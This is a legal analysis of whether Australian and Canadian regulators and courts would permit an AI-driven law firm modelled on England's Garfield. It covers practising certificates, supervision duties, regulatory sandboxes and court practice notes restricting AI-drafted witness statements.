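The regulator has more control over the solicitor. Under section 45, it must refuse a certificate to anyone it considers unfit to hold one. Section 53 lets it attach conditions that are reasonable, relevant and of a kind that the law or the Uniform Rules permit. An Australian regulator that wanted to copy the SRA's ban on proposing case law would most obviously do so through a condition on the solicitor's certificate, though the rules might not allow it.

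Once the firm is open, the regulator can audit it and give directions about its management systems. A tribunal can disqualify a firm that ignores those directions. The Uniform Rules can also exclude a company from being an incorporated legal practice or exempt a class of entities from the ban on unqualified practice. So the authorities could bar AI-driven firms, or let some of them operate without a solicitor, by changing the rules rather than the statute.

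Garfield's dependence on one lawyer would be a weakness in Australia. Section 106 requires an incorporated practice to stop providing legal services if it has no authorised principal for more than seven days. The regulator can appoint a stand-in, but a founder would be unwise to rely on that. An Australian version would be safer with a second qualified director from the start.

A software company might be tempted to hire a solicitor mainly for her practising certificate. *Principals for hire*, in the Law Society of NSW's journal (LSJ), confirms that the legislation does not prohibit this, but advises solicitors against taking responsibility for more than one practice. A principal who doesn't understand her responsibilities can harm clients and face discipline. Young designed Garfield's legal process, so he is much better placed to supervise it than a solicitor who works one day a week on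 a product built before she joined.

The firm would also need to consider whether it receives trust money, which a law practice must keep for the client under special accounting rules. Trust money includes fees that a client pays before the work is done and money that the client hands over to be passed to someone else, such as a court filing fee. Garfield's users pay in stages, so an Australian version could avoid holding trust money by billing for each document after preparing it and having clients pay the court directly. If the firm collected filing fees itself, its principal would need a certificate allowing her to receive trust money.

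Solicitors must also have professional indemnity insurance. Astris calls insurance a problem that an applicant has to solve but doesn't explain why. Before setting a premium, an insurer may well want to know how often a person reads the documents. No public insurance quote for such a firm seems to exist.

### How much the solicitor has to check

Section 34 of the Uniform Law makes each principal responsible for ensuring that the practice takes "reasonable steps" to provide its services in accordance with the law and with lawyers' professional obligations. A principal who fails to do this can be guilty of professional misconduct. The duty covers all the firm's legal services, so it applies whether a junior solicitor or a program wrote the draft. But the section does not define reasonable steps, and a firm could argue that thorough testing and regular sample checks are enough for simple letters.

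LSJ's *Strengthening your legal practice part 3* connects the principal's duty with rule 37 of the conduct rules, which requires the solicitor responsible for a matter to reasonably supervise the solicitors and other employees working on it. The rule doesn't fit an AI-driven firm very well, because software is neither a solicitor nor an employee. The Law Society of NSW's *A solicitor's guide to responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2026) nevertheless lists it among the relevant rules, and section 34 would cover any gap the rule leaves.

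Rule 4.1.3 requires solicitors to work competently and diligently, and rule 19 forbids them to mislead a court. Rule 17.1 may be the hardest for Garfield's design to satisfy. Under that rule, a solicitor who represents a client in a court case must make her own judgments about how to run it and may not act as the client's "mere mouthpiece". The SRA's safeguard of client approval does not help satisfy rule 17.1, which exists partly to stop solicitors from doing whatever their clients approve.

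In December 2024, the regulators of the three Uniform Law states jointly explained how they apply these rules to AI. The Victorian Legal Services Board + Commissioner's *Statement on the use of AI in Australian legal practice* (2024), which contains that explanation, is the closest thing Australia has to an official position on Garfield's method. It covers any lawyer who uses AI and does not treat firms built around AI separately. Its most important requirement for Garfield is that lawyers who use AI to prepare documents must be "able and qualified to personally verify the information ..." and must make sure that the contents are accurate.

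Garfield would meet several of the statement's other expectations fairly easily:

- **Confidentiality:** Lawyers may not put confidential client information into public chatbots, and must check the contract terms of commercial tools. A firm that built its own system could do this once, before it opened.
- **Cost:** Charges must be fair, reasonable and proportionate, and bills must reflect work the firm's staff really did. Low fixed prices for each document should cause little trouble.
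- **Openness:** Lawyers should tell clients how they used AI, and tell courts and other lawyers where necessary. Garfield's letters already state that it is an AI product.

The regulators also recommend limiting AI to low-risk tasks that are easy to verify. One of their examples is a polite email, and Garfield's first reminder is almost exactly that. They would prohibit AI for riskier work such as translating advice into another language or analysing an unfamiliar legal concept. Witness statements appear on neither list. A solicitor who was not at the meeting in the Kensington bar can't verify what Taquidir and the business agreed there, only that the statement matches the uploaded messages and what Taquidir told the system.

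Parts of the statement are out of date. It describes AI tools as unable to "reason, understand, or advise", which was debatable in 2024 and is a poor description of the systems available two years later. But the expectation of personal checking is based instead on the risk that a document contains a convincingly worded mistake, and on who answers for that mistake. In a message published with the Victorian Legal Services Board + Commissioner's *Statement on the use of artificial intelligence in Australian legal practice* (2024), Fiona McLeay, then Victoria's commissioner, wrote that the duty to provide accurate legal information belongs to the lawyer and not to the program. The regulators also promised to review the guidance regularly, so it could become more permissive.

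The guidance is similar elsewhere. The ACT Law Society (2025) based its guidance on the joint statement and tells Canberra's lawyers that a qualified practitioner should review AI output. The Queensland Law Society's *No.37 Artificial Intelligence in Legal Practice* has no statutory force, but a solicitor who followed it may find it easier to answer a complaint.

The Victorian Legal Services Board + Commissioner's *Commissioner update October 2025* (2025) reports that the regulator acted on a lawyer's practising certificate because he had submitted AI-generated case citations. The regulator called this an Australian first. According to Mondaq's *Use of AI leads to restriction of Australian lawyer's practising certificate*, the lawyer was the principal of his firm and had used an AI tool built into his practice management software. The tool produced a list and summary of authorities, some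 of which did not exist, and he did not verify them.

The board changed his certificate so that he could no longer act as a principal or handle trust money, and he had to work under supervision for two years. Garfield's ban on proposing case law would probably have prevented his mistake. An Australian Garfield with one solicitor would have to close within about a week of the same penalty unless it could find another principal. A regulator therefore has considerable power over such a firm even though it never approved the company.

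### Three opinions on a firm like Garfield

The three Australian publications that considered the law reached different answers:

| Source | Would the law allow it? | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The Lawyer Mag | Garfield's model "does not map directly" onto Australian structures | A human lawyer must hold the practising certificate, and no regulator has moved to approve an AI-only practice |
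| Astris Law | Probably, because Australia already has the corporate structures | Nobody has applied, so there is no precedent |
| QLS Proctor | Yes in principle, with no theoretical limit on automation | A lawyer's duties make it hard to do without a human reviewer, except in a "self-service limited retainer" |

The Lawyer Mag is right that the law requires a human lawyer, but it treats this as an obstacle only because it overlooks Young's role in Garfield. An incorporated practice with a solicitor as a director is quite close to the firm's English structure. The magazine also appears to be right that no regulator has approved an AI-only practice, but in the Uniform Law states the regulator licenses the lawyer, and the company only notifies it.

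Astris is right about the structures and the history. New South Wales has allowed incorporated legal practices since 2001, and Slater and Gordon, an Australian law firm, listed on the stock exchange in 2007, before England licensed its first firms with outside owners. But Astris is wrong to describe the missing step as a "Garfield style authorisation", because no such authorisation exists for a company to request in Sydney or Melbourne.

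This weakens Astris's commercial argument as well. If Garfield's protection from competitors comes from its approval, an Australian firm would have much less, because a rival with a suitable solicitor could give notice and open two weeks later. Astris has a reason to make approval sound difficult and valuable, since its page *AI in Licensed Professions* sells a fixed-fee "First Approval Program". The program starts with an analysis of whether the product needs a licence and goes on to a strategy for approaching the regulator. Some founders might still pay for that help, mainly for advice on how to supervise the software, because a solicitor would be risking her career on the firm's supervision.

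QLS Proctor's opinion fits the statutes and conduct rules best. It concerns Queensland, where section 117 of the Legal Profession Act governs the legal practitioner director, the equivalent of the authorised principal. Its reasoning also applies in the Uniform Law states because it depends largely on shared conduct rules. If the director ensures proper supervision, the firm may automate as much as it likes. But in Proctor's view, someone with enough knowledge of the facts and the law must review the evidence and draft material "before supplying it to the client".

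That wording could require a change to Garfield's process. Young has not made clear whether he reads a draft before the client does. An Australian version could have a solicitor review each draft before the client sees it, but clients would then wait longer, perhaps until Monday for a draft finished on Saturday night.

Proctor does not explain its exception for a self-service limited retainer. Under a limited retainer, the lawyer does only part of the work and the client does the rest. The exception seems to mean that a client could use the software to prepare her own claim, while the firm promised only to supply the tool. This might work for a reminder letter or a simple claim form, but it poorly describes what Garfield did for Taquidir, because the system drafted four witness statements and the firm instructed a barrister for her.

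A firm on a limited retainer is also still responsible for the work it agrees to do. If that work is drafting a claim, section 34 still applies to the draft. The joint statement doesn't exempt limited retainers either, and a regulator might suspect that a firm had called its retainer limited to avoid paying a solicitor. So the exception is too uncertain to support a business on its own.

Garfield's present arrangement, in which Young reads every document, would probably be lawful in Australia, provided each review was long enough for the document. Checking only samples would be defensible for simple reminders, but much harder to defend for claims and witness statements, because the regulators expect a qualified person to verify the contents. The current guidance offers little support for dropping human review altogether.

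As a compromise, a solicitor should have time to read every contested file in full, check each claim form more briefly and sample the reminders. At Garfield's present rate, about six of its claims a year are contested, and even if the firm grew tenfold there would be only about 60. The claim forms would take more of her time, but they are shorter and more alike.

### Faculti Lawyers and other local firms

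Australia already has law firms that put AI at the centre of their work. The most prominent is Faculti Lawyers, which the national firm Thomson Geer launched on 25 May 2026 while shortening its own name to Thomsons. *Thomson Geer rebrands as Thomsons, launches 'spin-out' firm* (Robbie, 2026) describes Faculti as an incorporated legal practice for large institutions with a constant flow of routine legal work. It combines lawyers, technologists and operations staff with its own AI platform, Fai.

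Faculti uses the legal form that an Australian Garfield would need, and neither its owner nor the press mentioned any special approval. In most other ways it is a different business. LawFuel's *Australian Firm Thomsons Bets on AI* reports that Faculti started with about 114 staff and works mainly in banking and finance, property, insurance and aged care. Its clients can judge a law firm's work and switch firms if they don't like it, whereas most of Garfield's customers are people and small businesses who can't tell whether a pleading is any good.

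The two firms also use lawyers differently. Adrian Tembel, Thomsons' chief executive partner, told Robbie that qualified lawyers "remain central" at Faculti and that removing them was not the aim. Neither report explains how much of a document Fai writes or how the lawyers check it. Faculti is therefore good evidence that an established firm can build a practice around AI in Australia, but it offers little evidence on whether one solicitor could supervise hundreds of small claims.

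Lawpath Legal's customers are more like Garfield's. Its advertisement, *A law firm built on AI and real lawyers*, offers small businesses fixed-price help with matters such as contracts and employment, and promises experienced lawyers "who step in when it matters". If this means the lawyers see only some of the work, Lawpath may already face the question of how much a solicitor has to check. But the advertising phrase could equally describe a firm where a lawyer approves everything.

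The idea predates the current generation of AI. In November 2017, Musgrave (2017) reported in *Law firm without lawyers opens its doors* that Adrian Cartland, an Adelaide tax lawyer, had put his Ailira software in a Darwin shopping centre under the name "Law Firm Without Lawyers". It was to start with wills and also help with documents for business structures and asset protection. Unlike Garfield's work, none of this involved suing anyone.

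No application, approval or refusal for a Garfield-style firm was known in Australia by early December 2026. In November, Astris was still telling potential clients that nobody had set one up. This is weak evidence in the Uniform Law states, where a company has to give 14 days' notice but does not have to apply. A software business with a suitable solicitor on its board could have given notice months ago, and few people outside the regulator would know unless it advertised how it worked.

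## Whether Canadian law would allow a similar firm

Ownership is the biggest legal difference between Canada and Australia for a firm like Garfield. Daniel Long, its physicist co-founder, could hold shares in a Sydney version, but not in an ordinary law corporation in Toronto or Vancouver. Ontario and British Columbia would probably both allow a firm owned by a lawyer who read the software's drafts, as Philip Young says he does. In Ontario, a licensed paralegal could take the lawyer's place. In either province, a company with no licensed person responsible for it would be practising law illegally unless the regulator made an exception.

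Each province licenses its own legal profession. In most provinces, a law society issues the licences and disciplines the people who hold them. Outside Quebec, Canadian lawyers qualify as both barristers and solicitors, so the lawyer who checks a claim can also argue it in court.

### Ontario

Unauthorised practice means providing, without a licence, legal services reserved to licensed people or firms. Ontario defines those services more clearly than the Australian statutes do. Under section 1 of the Government of Ontario's *Law Society Act* (1990), a person provides legal services by applying "legal principles and legal judgment" to somebody's circumstances or objectives. The Act's examples include drafting or completing a document on another person's behalf for use in a court case. Deciding which documents to file, or when and how to file them, counts as representing that person.

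Garfield's software does all of this, so an unlicensed company selling the same product in Ontario would meet the definition at nearly every step. Its best defence would be the Act's exemption for people who act for themselves. It could argue that the customer writes her own claim and uses the software only as a tool.

The Department of Justice Canada's *Appendix* on provincial rules notes that people across Canada generally accept that giving out legal information is not practising law. The term "legal information" would fairly describe a blank form with instructions, but not a system that writes witness statements.

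The Law Society of Ontario, the province's legal regulator, writes in its answers to common questions that legal technology services sold directly to consumers "are breaking the rules", though some providers may not know it. This opinion would not bind a court. General chatbots will draft a claim for anyone in Ontario who asks, so the law society evidently doesn't act against every service its opinion covers.

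When the Law Society of Ontario does act against an unlicensed provider, it often starts with a letter telling the provider to stop, which usually works, according to its *Taking action against illegal practitioners*. It can also prosecute, and the maximum fine is C$25,000 for a first offence and C$50,000 for each later one. A court can order the provider to stop even without a prosecution. Under the Government of Ontario's *Solicitors Act* (1990), an unlicensed person who conducts someone else's case also commits contempt of court and cannot collect a fee for the work.

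Ontario licenses independent paralegals as well as lawyers, and the Law Society of Ontario's *By-Law 4* (2021) sets out the classes of licence. The Department of Justice Canada explains that paralegals may advise, draft and negotiate only in connection with proceedings before certain courts and tribunals. They can't draw up a will or a commercial contract. Those courts include the Small Claims Court, so a paralegal could do everything Young does in an unpaid invoice case.

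Having read the file, she could also do Dominic Li's part and present the case in court, for a fee the firm could quote at the start.

A lawyer or paralegal can run a firm as a sole proprietor without getting the software approved. She can also practise through a professional corporation, which needs a certificate of authorization from the law society. Ontario's Business Corporations Act requires members of the profession to own all of the corporation's shares. As an exception, the province lets not-for-profit organisations employ lawyers and paralegals to serve the people they already help, but this would not cover a business like Garfield.

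Long could still profit from an Ontario version in other ways. Ontario lets lawyers form partnerships with people whose work supports their own if the lawyers keep control, and an engineer who worked in the firm might qualify. He could instead own a separate technology company that supplied the software to a paralegal-owned firm. The Law Society of Ontario's *Complete Paralegal Rules of Conduct* use the term "affiliation" for a paralegal regularly joining with an outside business to deliver services. A flat fee for the software would be safer than a share of the firm's income, because the conduct rules restrict fee sharing with unlicensed people.

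These arrangements are workable but less attractive to investors. Someone who invests in the technology company would own none of the law firm, and the paralegal could switch to another supplier.

**Supervision.** Ontario's conduct rules make lawyers and paralegals completely responsible for their practices and require them to directly supervise the staff they give tasks to. Like its Australian counterpart, the supervision rule fits software badly, but the responsibility rule covers software too. Owens reports that the Law Society of Ontario has been clear that a human must independently verify AI output. Young's present practice would probably meet that standard, but his plan to check only samples would be as hard to defend in Toronto as in Melbourne.

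### British Columbia

British Columbia's *Legal Profession Act* (1998) governs lawyers now, and the similarly named *Legal Professions Act*, passed in 2024, is meant to replace it.

British Columbia's 1998 Act defines the practice of law to include giving legal advice and drawing a document for use in a proceeding. Offering to do these things also counts, so an unlicensed company could break the law just by advertising them. The definition excludes work that a non-lawyer does without a fee or reward from the person being helped. Ontario has no such exception, so a free chatbot might be lawful in British Columbia but not in Ontario. The exception wouldn't cover a firm that charged even £2 for a letter. Section 15 separately bars unlicensed people from starting or conducting a court case for someone else, whether or not they charge.

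The same section lets employees of a lawyer or law firm do legal work under a practising lawyer's supervision. Software is not an employee, but a lawyer who reads a draft, corrects it and sends it out has arguably drawn the document herself. That argument is weaker if she has never seen the draft. So the Act gives a firm another reason to keep a human reviewer, apart from anything in the conduct rules.

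British Columbia's ownership rules are similar to Ontario's. Only practising lawyers or their law corporations may own voting shares in a law corporation, and its directors must be practising lawyers.

British Columbia does not license independent paralegals, so an AI-driven firm there would need a lawyer. According to the Department of Justice Canada, the legislature passed amendments to permit such licences, with the law society's encouragement, but the society's members then voted to block them. By March 2023 the law society was asking the government to bring the amendments into force. The Attorney General declined because the new Act would cover paralegals anyway, according to the Law Society of British Columbia's *Updates and timeline* (2026).

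A company without a lawyer can operate lawfully only if it gets an exemption. Under section 18.3 of the 1998 Act, the law society's executive director may exempt an applicant from the ban if the service will improve access to legal help and "will not pose a significant risk to the public". She can attach conditions and revoke the exemption if the applicant breaks them. Applicants must describe their education, training and credentials, which suggests the drafters were thinking of individuals. But the exemption sections don't expressly exclude a company that relies on software, and the test suits such a company fairly well.

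### British Columbia's 2024 Act

The new Act would replace the law society with a single regulator, Legal Professions British Columbia, for lawyers, notaries and a new profession of regulated paralegals. Lawyers elected by other lawyers would be a minority on its board (Mach, 2026, *Law that replaces Law Society of BC, diminishes bar's self-regulation is constitutional*). The law society and the Trial Lawyers Association of BC challenged the Act, arguing that it failed to protect lawyers' independence.

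Chief Justice Ronald Skolrood of the Supreme Court of British Columbia dismissed the challenge on 29 April 2026 in *Law Society of British Columbia v. British Columbia (Attorney General)* (2026). Both organisations filed appeals in May. The Government of British Columbia's copy of the Act listed sections 1 to 214, which contain all the main rules, as not in force in December 2025. In July 2026, the law society was still describing preparations for the change, and no start date had been found by early December.

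If the Act comes into force, the regulated paralegals will matter most to a firm like Garfield. The government consulted the public in January and February 2026 on what these paralegals should be allowed to do. It will decide this by regulation, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Legal professions reform*. If the regulation covers small claims, a paralegal could supervise the software in Vancouver much as one could in Toronto.

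The government may also gain some power over services that involve no lawyer. JURIST's *British Columbia court upholds law that replaces lawyer self-regulating authority* (2026) reports Skolrood's finding that the government's power to make regulations is meant only for legal services provided by non-lawyers. The government might be able to use that power to permit automated debt claims. But the British Columbia bill also banned unauthorised practice, so an unlicensed company could not simply open once the Act took effect.

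### Alberta

Alberta's official position is the strictest of the three. The Law Society of Alberta says that, outside its sandbox, only its active practising members can provide legal services and non-lawyers cannot own law firms.

Practice has been looser. The Department of Justice Canada found a significant number of independent paralegals working for a fee in Alberta without a licence or a lawyer's supervision. Some relied on statutes that let an "agent" represent people in certain provincial proceedings. Others did work those statutes didn't cover, and the law society knew of this and even encouraged it when the work was simple and the risk low. A company selling automated debt claims could argue that it does the same kind of work. But that account is several years old, and building a business on a regulator's tolerance is risky.

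Amendments to Alberta's statute were due to take effect on 1 September 2026. *Alberta legal regulator president highlights Legal Professions Act changes in update letter* (So, 2026) lists amendments on matters such as complaints, appeals and compulsory training, but none that changes who may practise law or own a firm.

### The sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a provider offer a service that the ordinary rules would bar, subject to conditions and monitoring. All three provinces set one up around the start of the decade, and Owens mentioned none of them.

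| | Ontario | British Columbia | Alberta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved providers | At least 4 | At least 12 | 4 in September 2025 |
| Providers identified as using AI | None | None | None |
| Insurance | Required | Optional, but a provider without it must tell consumers | Must suit the risk |
| Latest known status | Five-year term ended in October 2026; no extension or closure announced | Open in August 2026, with no end date | Applications paused in July 2026 |

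The board of Ontario's law society approved a scheme called Access to Innovation (A2I) in April 2021, and it opened that October as a five-year pilot, according to the Law Society of Ontario's *Technology Task Force*. The society's *Law Society's Access to Innovation project is accepting applications* states that the pilot accepts technology for "any legal function", so debt claims are within its scope.

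The Law Society of Ontario's *How to apply* describes two stages. The applicant first explains the idea and gets the law society's comments. In the second stage, the law society looks more closely at security, privacy, insurance and complaint handling, then tries out the finished product. A successful applicant may operate for a renewable term without breaking the rules on legal services, and can later receive a permit to continue.

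An applicant to A2I does not have to be a lawyer or a paralegal, a major difference from Garfield's English licence. A2I relies more on insurance and testing, so a customer who received a bad claim form might get compensation but would have no licensed person to complain about.

A debt-claim service in A2I could still risk contempt if it filed claims in its customers' names. The *Solicitors Act* exempts only the parties to a case and people licensed under the *Law Society Act*, and an A2I participant may have permission without a licence. It would be safer for the service to prepare the documents and let customers file their own claims.

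The first approval took more than a year. It went to Willful, an online wills service, in November 2022, according to the Law Society of Ontario's *Law Society's Access to Innovation project approves Willful as first participant* (2022). The second went to Doormat, which handles the legal side of buying a home. LegalWills (2023) and ClearEstate (2024) later announced their own approvals. Three of the four known participants therefore deal with wills and estates, and none conducts claims in court.

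It isn't clear whether A2I is still running. The law society was inviting applications in November 2025, and an essay published in September 2026 still described the program as active, but the pilot's five-year term ended in October 2026. Permits already granted may well remain valid after the pilot ends, but a new applicant would have to ask the law society whether it still accepts applications.

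**British Columbia.** The province's sandbox looks the most promising for an AI-driven service. The Law Society of British Columbia's *About the innovation sandbox* invites proposals that use AI or new business structures, and lists money and debt among the problems people lack help with. It cites a 2020 survey in which 85% of residents with a serious legal problem got no help or got it from someone other than a lawyer.

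Staff review each proposal, and an advisory group then considers whether the service would be competent, ethical and useful, and whether it carries serious risks. The law society's executive committee decides. Successful applicants get a "no-action" letter, a promise not to prosecute them or seek an injunction while they keep to the letter's conditions. They must also report every month, according to the Law Society of British Columbia's *Frequently asked questions*.

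The letter does not endorse the provider's competence or give any right to speak in court. It also leaves the statutory ban in place, whereas an exemption under section 18.3 would lift it. A company planning to file thousands of claims would have good reason to want the exemption.

At least two participants do work close to Garfield's. The Law Society of British Columbia's *New legal services pilots added to Law Society's innovation sandbox* lists Michelle Haigh, who gives legal advice and services for small claims, and Tracy Laninga, whose broader practice includes small claims. Neither appears to use automated drafting. SimpleArb, a digital tool for negotiating settlements, was the closest to Garfield's technology in the first group, according to the law society's *First applicants accepted to the Law Society's innovation sandbox*. The law society has therefore accepted non-lawyers who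 help with small claims and software that helps settle disputes, but not yet a product that does both.

Willful and LegalWills have approval in both Ontario and British Columbia. *Innovation Sandbox Proposal* (Avison, 2022), the law society's letter to LegalWills, describes the scheme as being for services that would otherwise break the Act or the law society's rules. Neither province accepted the other's approval as enough, so an automated claims service would probably have to apply separately in each.

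The Law Society of Alberta will not approve legal advice from non-lawyers. It defines advice as analysing the facts and recommending a course of action under the law. Garfield's system does something very similar when it assesses a debtor's reasons for not paying, so a version without a lawyer would probably not be approved.

A version with a lawyer and outside owners would have a better chance. The Law Society of Alberta's *Approved Sandbox Participants* includes VisaPlace, an immigration service that operates through a type of Arizona firm that non-lawyers may own. The law society agreed not to enforce several rules against VisaPlace, including its definition of a law firm and its limits on fee sharing. This is the best Canadian precedent for Long's position as a part-owner, but it is of little use to new applicants while applications are paused, and the law society has not said when they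 will resume.

There appears to be no published overall evaluation of any of the three schemes. British Columbia collects monthly figures, and Ontario promised annual reports to its board when it approved the pilot, according to the Law Society of Ontario's *Law Society to launch innovative technological legal services pilot project*. After about five years, the public can't tell how many customers these providers served or how many complained.

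Saskatchewan has had more success with a different experiment, which gave limited licences to people who are not lawyers. The regulator approved 38 licences over four years, and the holders served 9,165 clients, or about 240 each (Davidson, 2026, *Law Society of Saskatchewan annual report details limited licensing, public complaints portal*). The province then made the licences permanent. This is weak evidence about software, but it shows that a Canadian pilot can lead to a lasting change in who may practise.

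The absence of AI providers is surprising because lawyers expected them to take part. Benattar and Robertson (2022), in *The Law Society of Ontario Coming to Play in the Regulatory Sandbox*, gave businesses that use AI as an example of whom the scheme was for. Timing partly explains the absence, since Ontario approved Willful two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the other known Ontario participants joined within the next 14 months. AI companies may also have applied and failed without the public knowing, because British Columbia publishes only successful proposals and Ontario keeps its talks with applicants confidential.

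### What the law societies say about AI

Canadian guidance on AI is mostly for lawyers who use it as a tool. The main Ontario document, the Law Society of Ontario's white paper *Licensee use of generative artificial intelligence* (April 2024), explains how the existing conduct rules apply when lawyers and paralegals use generative AI to help deliver services. A paralegal who ran an AI-driven firm would have to follow it, but it doesn't set criteria for approving such a firm.

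The white paper still appears to be current. *The Competence Gap* (Lim, 2026), a prize-winning essay for the Canadian Bar Association, treated it as the law society's guidance in September 2026, and no replacement has been found. Lim criticises the white paper for concentrating on risk and offering little help to small firms that can't afford to assess the technology. She also cites a comment on rule 3.1-2 of the lawyers' conduct rules, which says lawyers should understand and be able to use technology relevant to their practice. A lawyer who built a firm around software she did not understand would struggle to meet that standard.

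In April 2026 the Law Society of Ontario (2026) published papers for a course with a session on regulating legal services "in a ChatGPT World". They included a progress report on adding generative AI to Guided Pathways, a legal education charity's online tool that helps people fill in legal forms. The papers do not change the rules, but they suggest that Ontario's regulator has already encountered automated documents.

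British Columbia and Alberta have also issued AI guidance for lawyers. Some lawyers in British Columbia are dissatisfied because the regulator tells them to evaluate AI tools, and they don't have the resources to do so. *Lawyers ask BC law society to create certified, 'safe' to use list* (Mach, 2026) describes a resolution, due for a vote on 8 July, that asked the law society to do more of this evaluation itself. A regulator that certified drafting tools for lawyers would learn much of what it needs to know to judge an AI-driven firm. According to Lim, Ontario's law society has so far not endorsed any legal technology.

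### How much the English trial changes

Owens argued that the trial made the arrival of such a firm in Canada a more concrete question. Existing law had already settled most of that question for a firm with a licensed owner. Ontario has licensed paralegals since 2007, and the *Law Society Act* does not require them to draft claims by hand. A paralegal who read the drafts could set up a small version of Garfield now, without relying on the Wandsworth result. Owens was right that Canada had no licensed equivalent in June, but an Ontario practice of this kind might go unnoticed, because the paralegal would hold the licence and it would not mention her software.

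The trial is more relevant to a company seeking an exemption or a place in a regulatory sandbox, since the company would have to persuade a regulator that the public would be safe. But the trial is weaker evidence for a company without a lawyer, because a solicitor was responsible for Garfield's documents and a barrister argued the case.

The remaining obstacles are as much commercial as legal. A founder who needs outside money will find it easier to raise in England or Australia, where investors can own part of the law firm. Expanding across Canada is also harder. A firm led by a paralegal would be the cheapest to start in Ontario, where a paralegal's licence is enough for small claims, but it would need a lawyer before it could take clients in British Columbia, which has no equivalent licence yet. A firm led by a lawyer could expand more easily, because British Columbia's law society can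 allow lawyers from other provinces to practise there.

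## What courts require of documents prepared with AI

A court can reject a document even if the firm that prepared it has a licence. Most of the file that Garfield prepared for Taquidir would probably satisfy the Canadian and Australian courts that hear small debt claims. The main exception is New South Wales, whose courts ban witness statements written by generative AI. England is also considering a restriction, which could affect Garfield directly.

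Most of these requirements appear in practice notes, which are a court's published instructions on how to prepare cases and documents. Some courts call them practice directions or notices. A senior court usually writes one first, and the lower courts that hear small debt claims may adopt it, write their own or do neither.

### New South Wales

The strictest Australian rules are in the New South Wales Supreme Court's practice note SC Gen 23, which took effect on 3 February 2025. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopts it and includes the full text. SC Gen 23 applies to lawyers and to people who represent themselves. It covers only generative AI, meaning software that creates new text, images or sounds, so it should not cover a form that software fills in from a template using fixed rules.

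Chief Justice Andrew Bell applied the note's restrictions to closed systems as well as open ones despite objections, according to Neilson (2024) in *'Not a substitute'*. A firm therefore can't avoid them by building its own system.

The note bans using generative AI to write a witness statement or an affidavit, which is a written statement that the witness swears or affirms is true. It also bans using generative AI to strengthen, dilute or rephrase what a witness has said. Every statement must include a declaration that generative AI was not used in any of these ways.

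In August 2025, the Uniform Rules Committee's *Uniform Civil Procedure (Amendment No 106) Rule 2025* added a limit on rephrasing by AI to New South Wales's existing court rule on AI-written affidavits. A firm therefore can't argue that its software only polished the witness's account. The software may still correct spelling and grammar.

The note allows work that is "merely preparatory" to a statement, so software could probably ask the client questions and put her messages in date order. The note also exempts transcription and translation, so a Sydney firm could let a witness dictate her account and then print what she said. The firm could also use fixed rules to place her typed answers in a form. These statements would be rougher than the ones Li praised, and a solicitor might need to spend an hour with the witness filling the gaps.

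The rules for other documents are looser:

- **Chronologies, indexes and summaries:** Generative AI may prepare these.
- **Written submissions:** AI may help, but the author must confirm in the document that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant. The author can't rely on AI alone for that check.
- **Pleadings:** The note has no special rule for these, the formal documents in which each side sets out its claim or defence.
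- **Documents obtained under compulsion:** Material from a subpoena, for example, may go into a generative AI program only if it stays on a controlled platform, serves only that case and trains no model.

The note does not list penalties. Neilson reported that a lawyer who broke the ban could face contempt proceedings and that the court would exclude the material. For a client like Taquidir, losing the statement could be the worse outcome, because her own account was much of her evidence.

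These rules apply to small debt claims. The Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* (2025) adopted SC Gen 23, including any later amendments, for all its proceedings from 12 January 2026. The court's Small Claims Division hears claims up to A$20,000, so it could hear one the size of Taquidir's, about A$13,000. The division usually decides cases on written statements, which makes the ban more of a burden there.

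The limits may change. In its *Statement regarding use of Gen AI* (2025), the Supreme Court of New South Wales invited lawyers to comment on the note in November 2025. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still listed the note as under review on 9 June 2026. Anyone planning a firm in Sydney should check for a newer version before designing the software around this one.

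### Victoria

Victoria allows AI in every kind of court document, provided someone checks the result. Practice note SC Gen 25, issued on 14 May 2026, sets the same basic duties for lawyers, litigants and witnesses (Supreme Court of Victoria, 2026). They are responsible for what they file, whether or not they used AI to help write it. They may not mislead the court about how they produced it, and in civil cases they must certify that a claim has a proper basis.

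The court asks for "particular caution" with evidence. An LLM may help to draft a witness statement, but the final statement must reflect the witness's own knowledge and words. Taquidir's statements could meet this test if she read them carefully and changed anything she would not have said herself.

The checking must involve "meaningful human control". The court does not accept one AI tool as a check on another, so a firm could not use a second LLM instead of its solicitor to review the first LLM's drafts. Garfield's rule-based checks may not count either, because the note's broad definition of AI might include them.

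Documents don't have to be labelled as AI-produced, but anyone who files one must be ready to say which parts AI produced and how they verified those parts. A firm like Garfield could record this information automatically as the client approves each step. Someone who drafted with a chatbot over several evenings might find it much harder to reconstruct.

Anyone can face a costs order over inaccurate documents. A lawyer who relies on unverified AI output may also have to pay costs personally and be referred to the state regulator.

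The County Court followed in June with practice note PNCCV 1-2026. According to The Lawyer Mag, the court requires AI-produced content to be current, accurate and applicable to the jurisdiction. Australasian Lawyer's *AI practice note, guidelines issued for Victorian County Court users, judicial officers* adds that any use of AI must comply with existing legal, ethical and professional requirements. Hall & Wilcox's *County Court of Victoria issues guidance on the use of AI* (2026) explains that the County Court, like the Supreme Court, drew on a report by the state's law reform commission.

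Neither court would normally hear a debt this small. It would go to the Magistrates' Court or, for many disputes about services, to the Victorian Civil and Administrative Tribunal (VCAT). VCAT has its own note on generative AI, PNVCAT 11, which a firm would have to check separately. The UNSW list shows no such note for the Magistrates' Court, but a firm would still be wise to follow SC Gen 25 there, since much of it restates duties that lawyers already have.

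Many Victorian lawyers may not know the courts' rules on AI. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Court user guidelines to support safe use of AI* cites a survey in which only 29.1% of respondents had read the court guidelines that SC Gen 25 later replaced. A firm built around AI has more reason than most firms to read the current rules.

### Queensland and the federal courts

Queensland's Practice Direction 5 of 2025, dated 24 September 2025, is much narrower. It concerns the accuracy of references in submissions, so it would require little of an AI-driven firm that never cites a case. QLS Proctor says it does not apply to pleadings or to letters sent before trial.

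Proctor also sees the direction as restating duties that lawyers already owe. A lawyer who signs a document or presents it to the court accepts responsibility for it and promises that she has taken reasonable steps to ensure the claim can be advanced. If the direction restates these duties, a lawyer who ignored it would risk the ordinary penalties for breaching her duty to the court.

The Queensland Civil and Administrative Tribunal (QCAT), which hears minor debt disputes up to A$25,000, has adopted the direction. The UNSW list shows no equivalent for the Magistrates Court, though Queensland's courts publish AI guidelines for non-lawyers.

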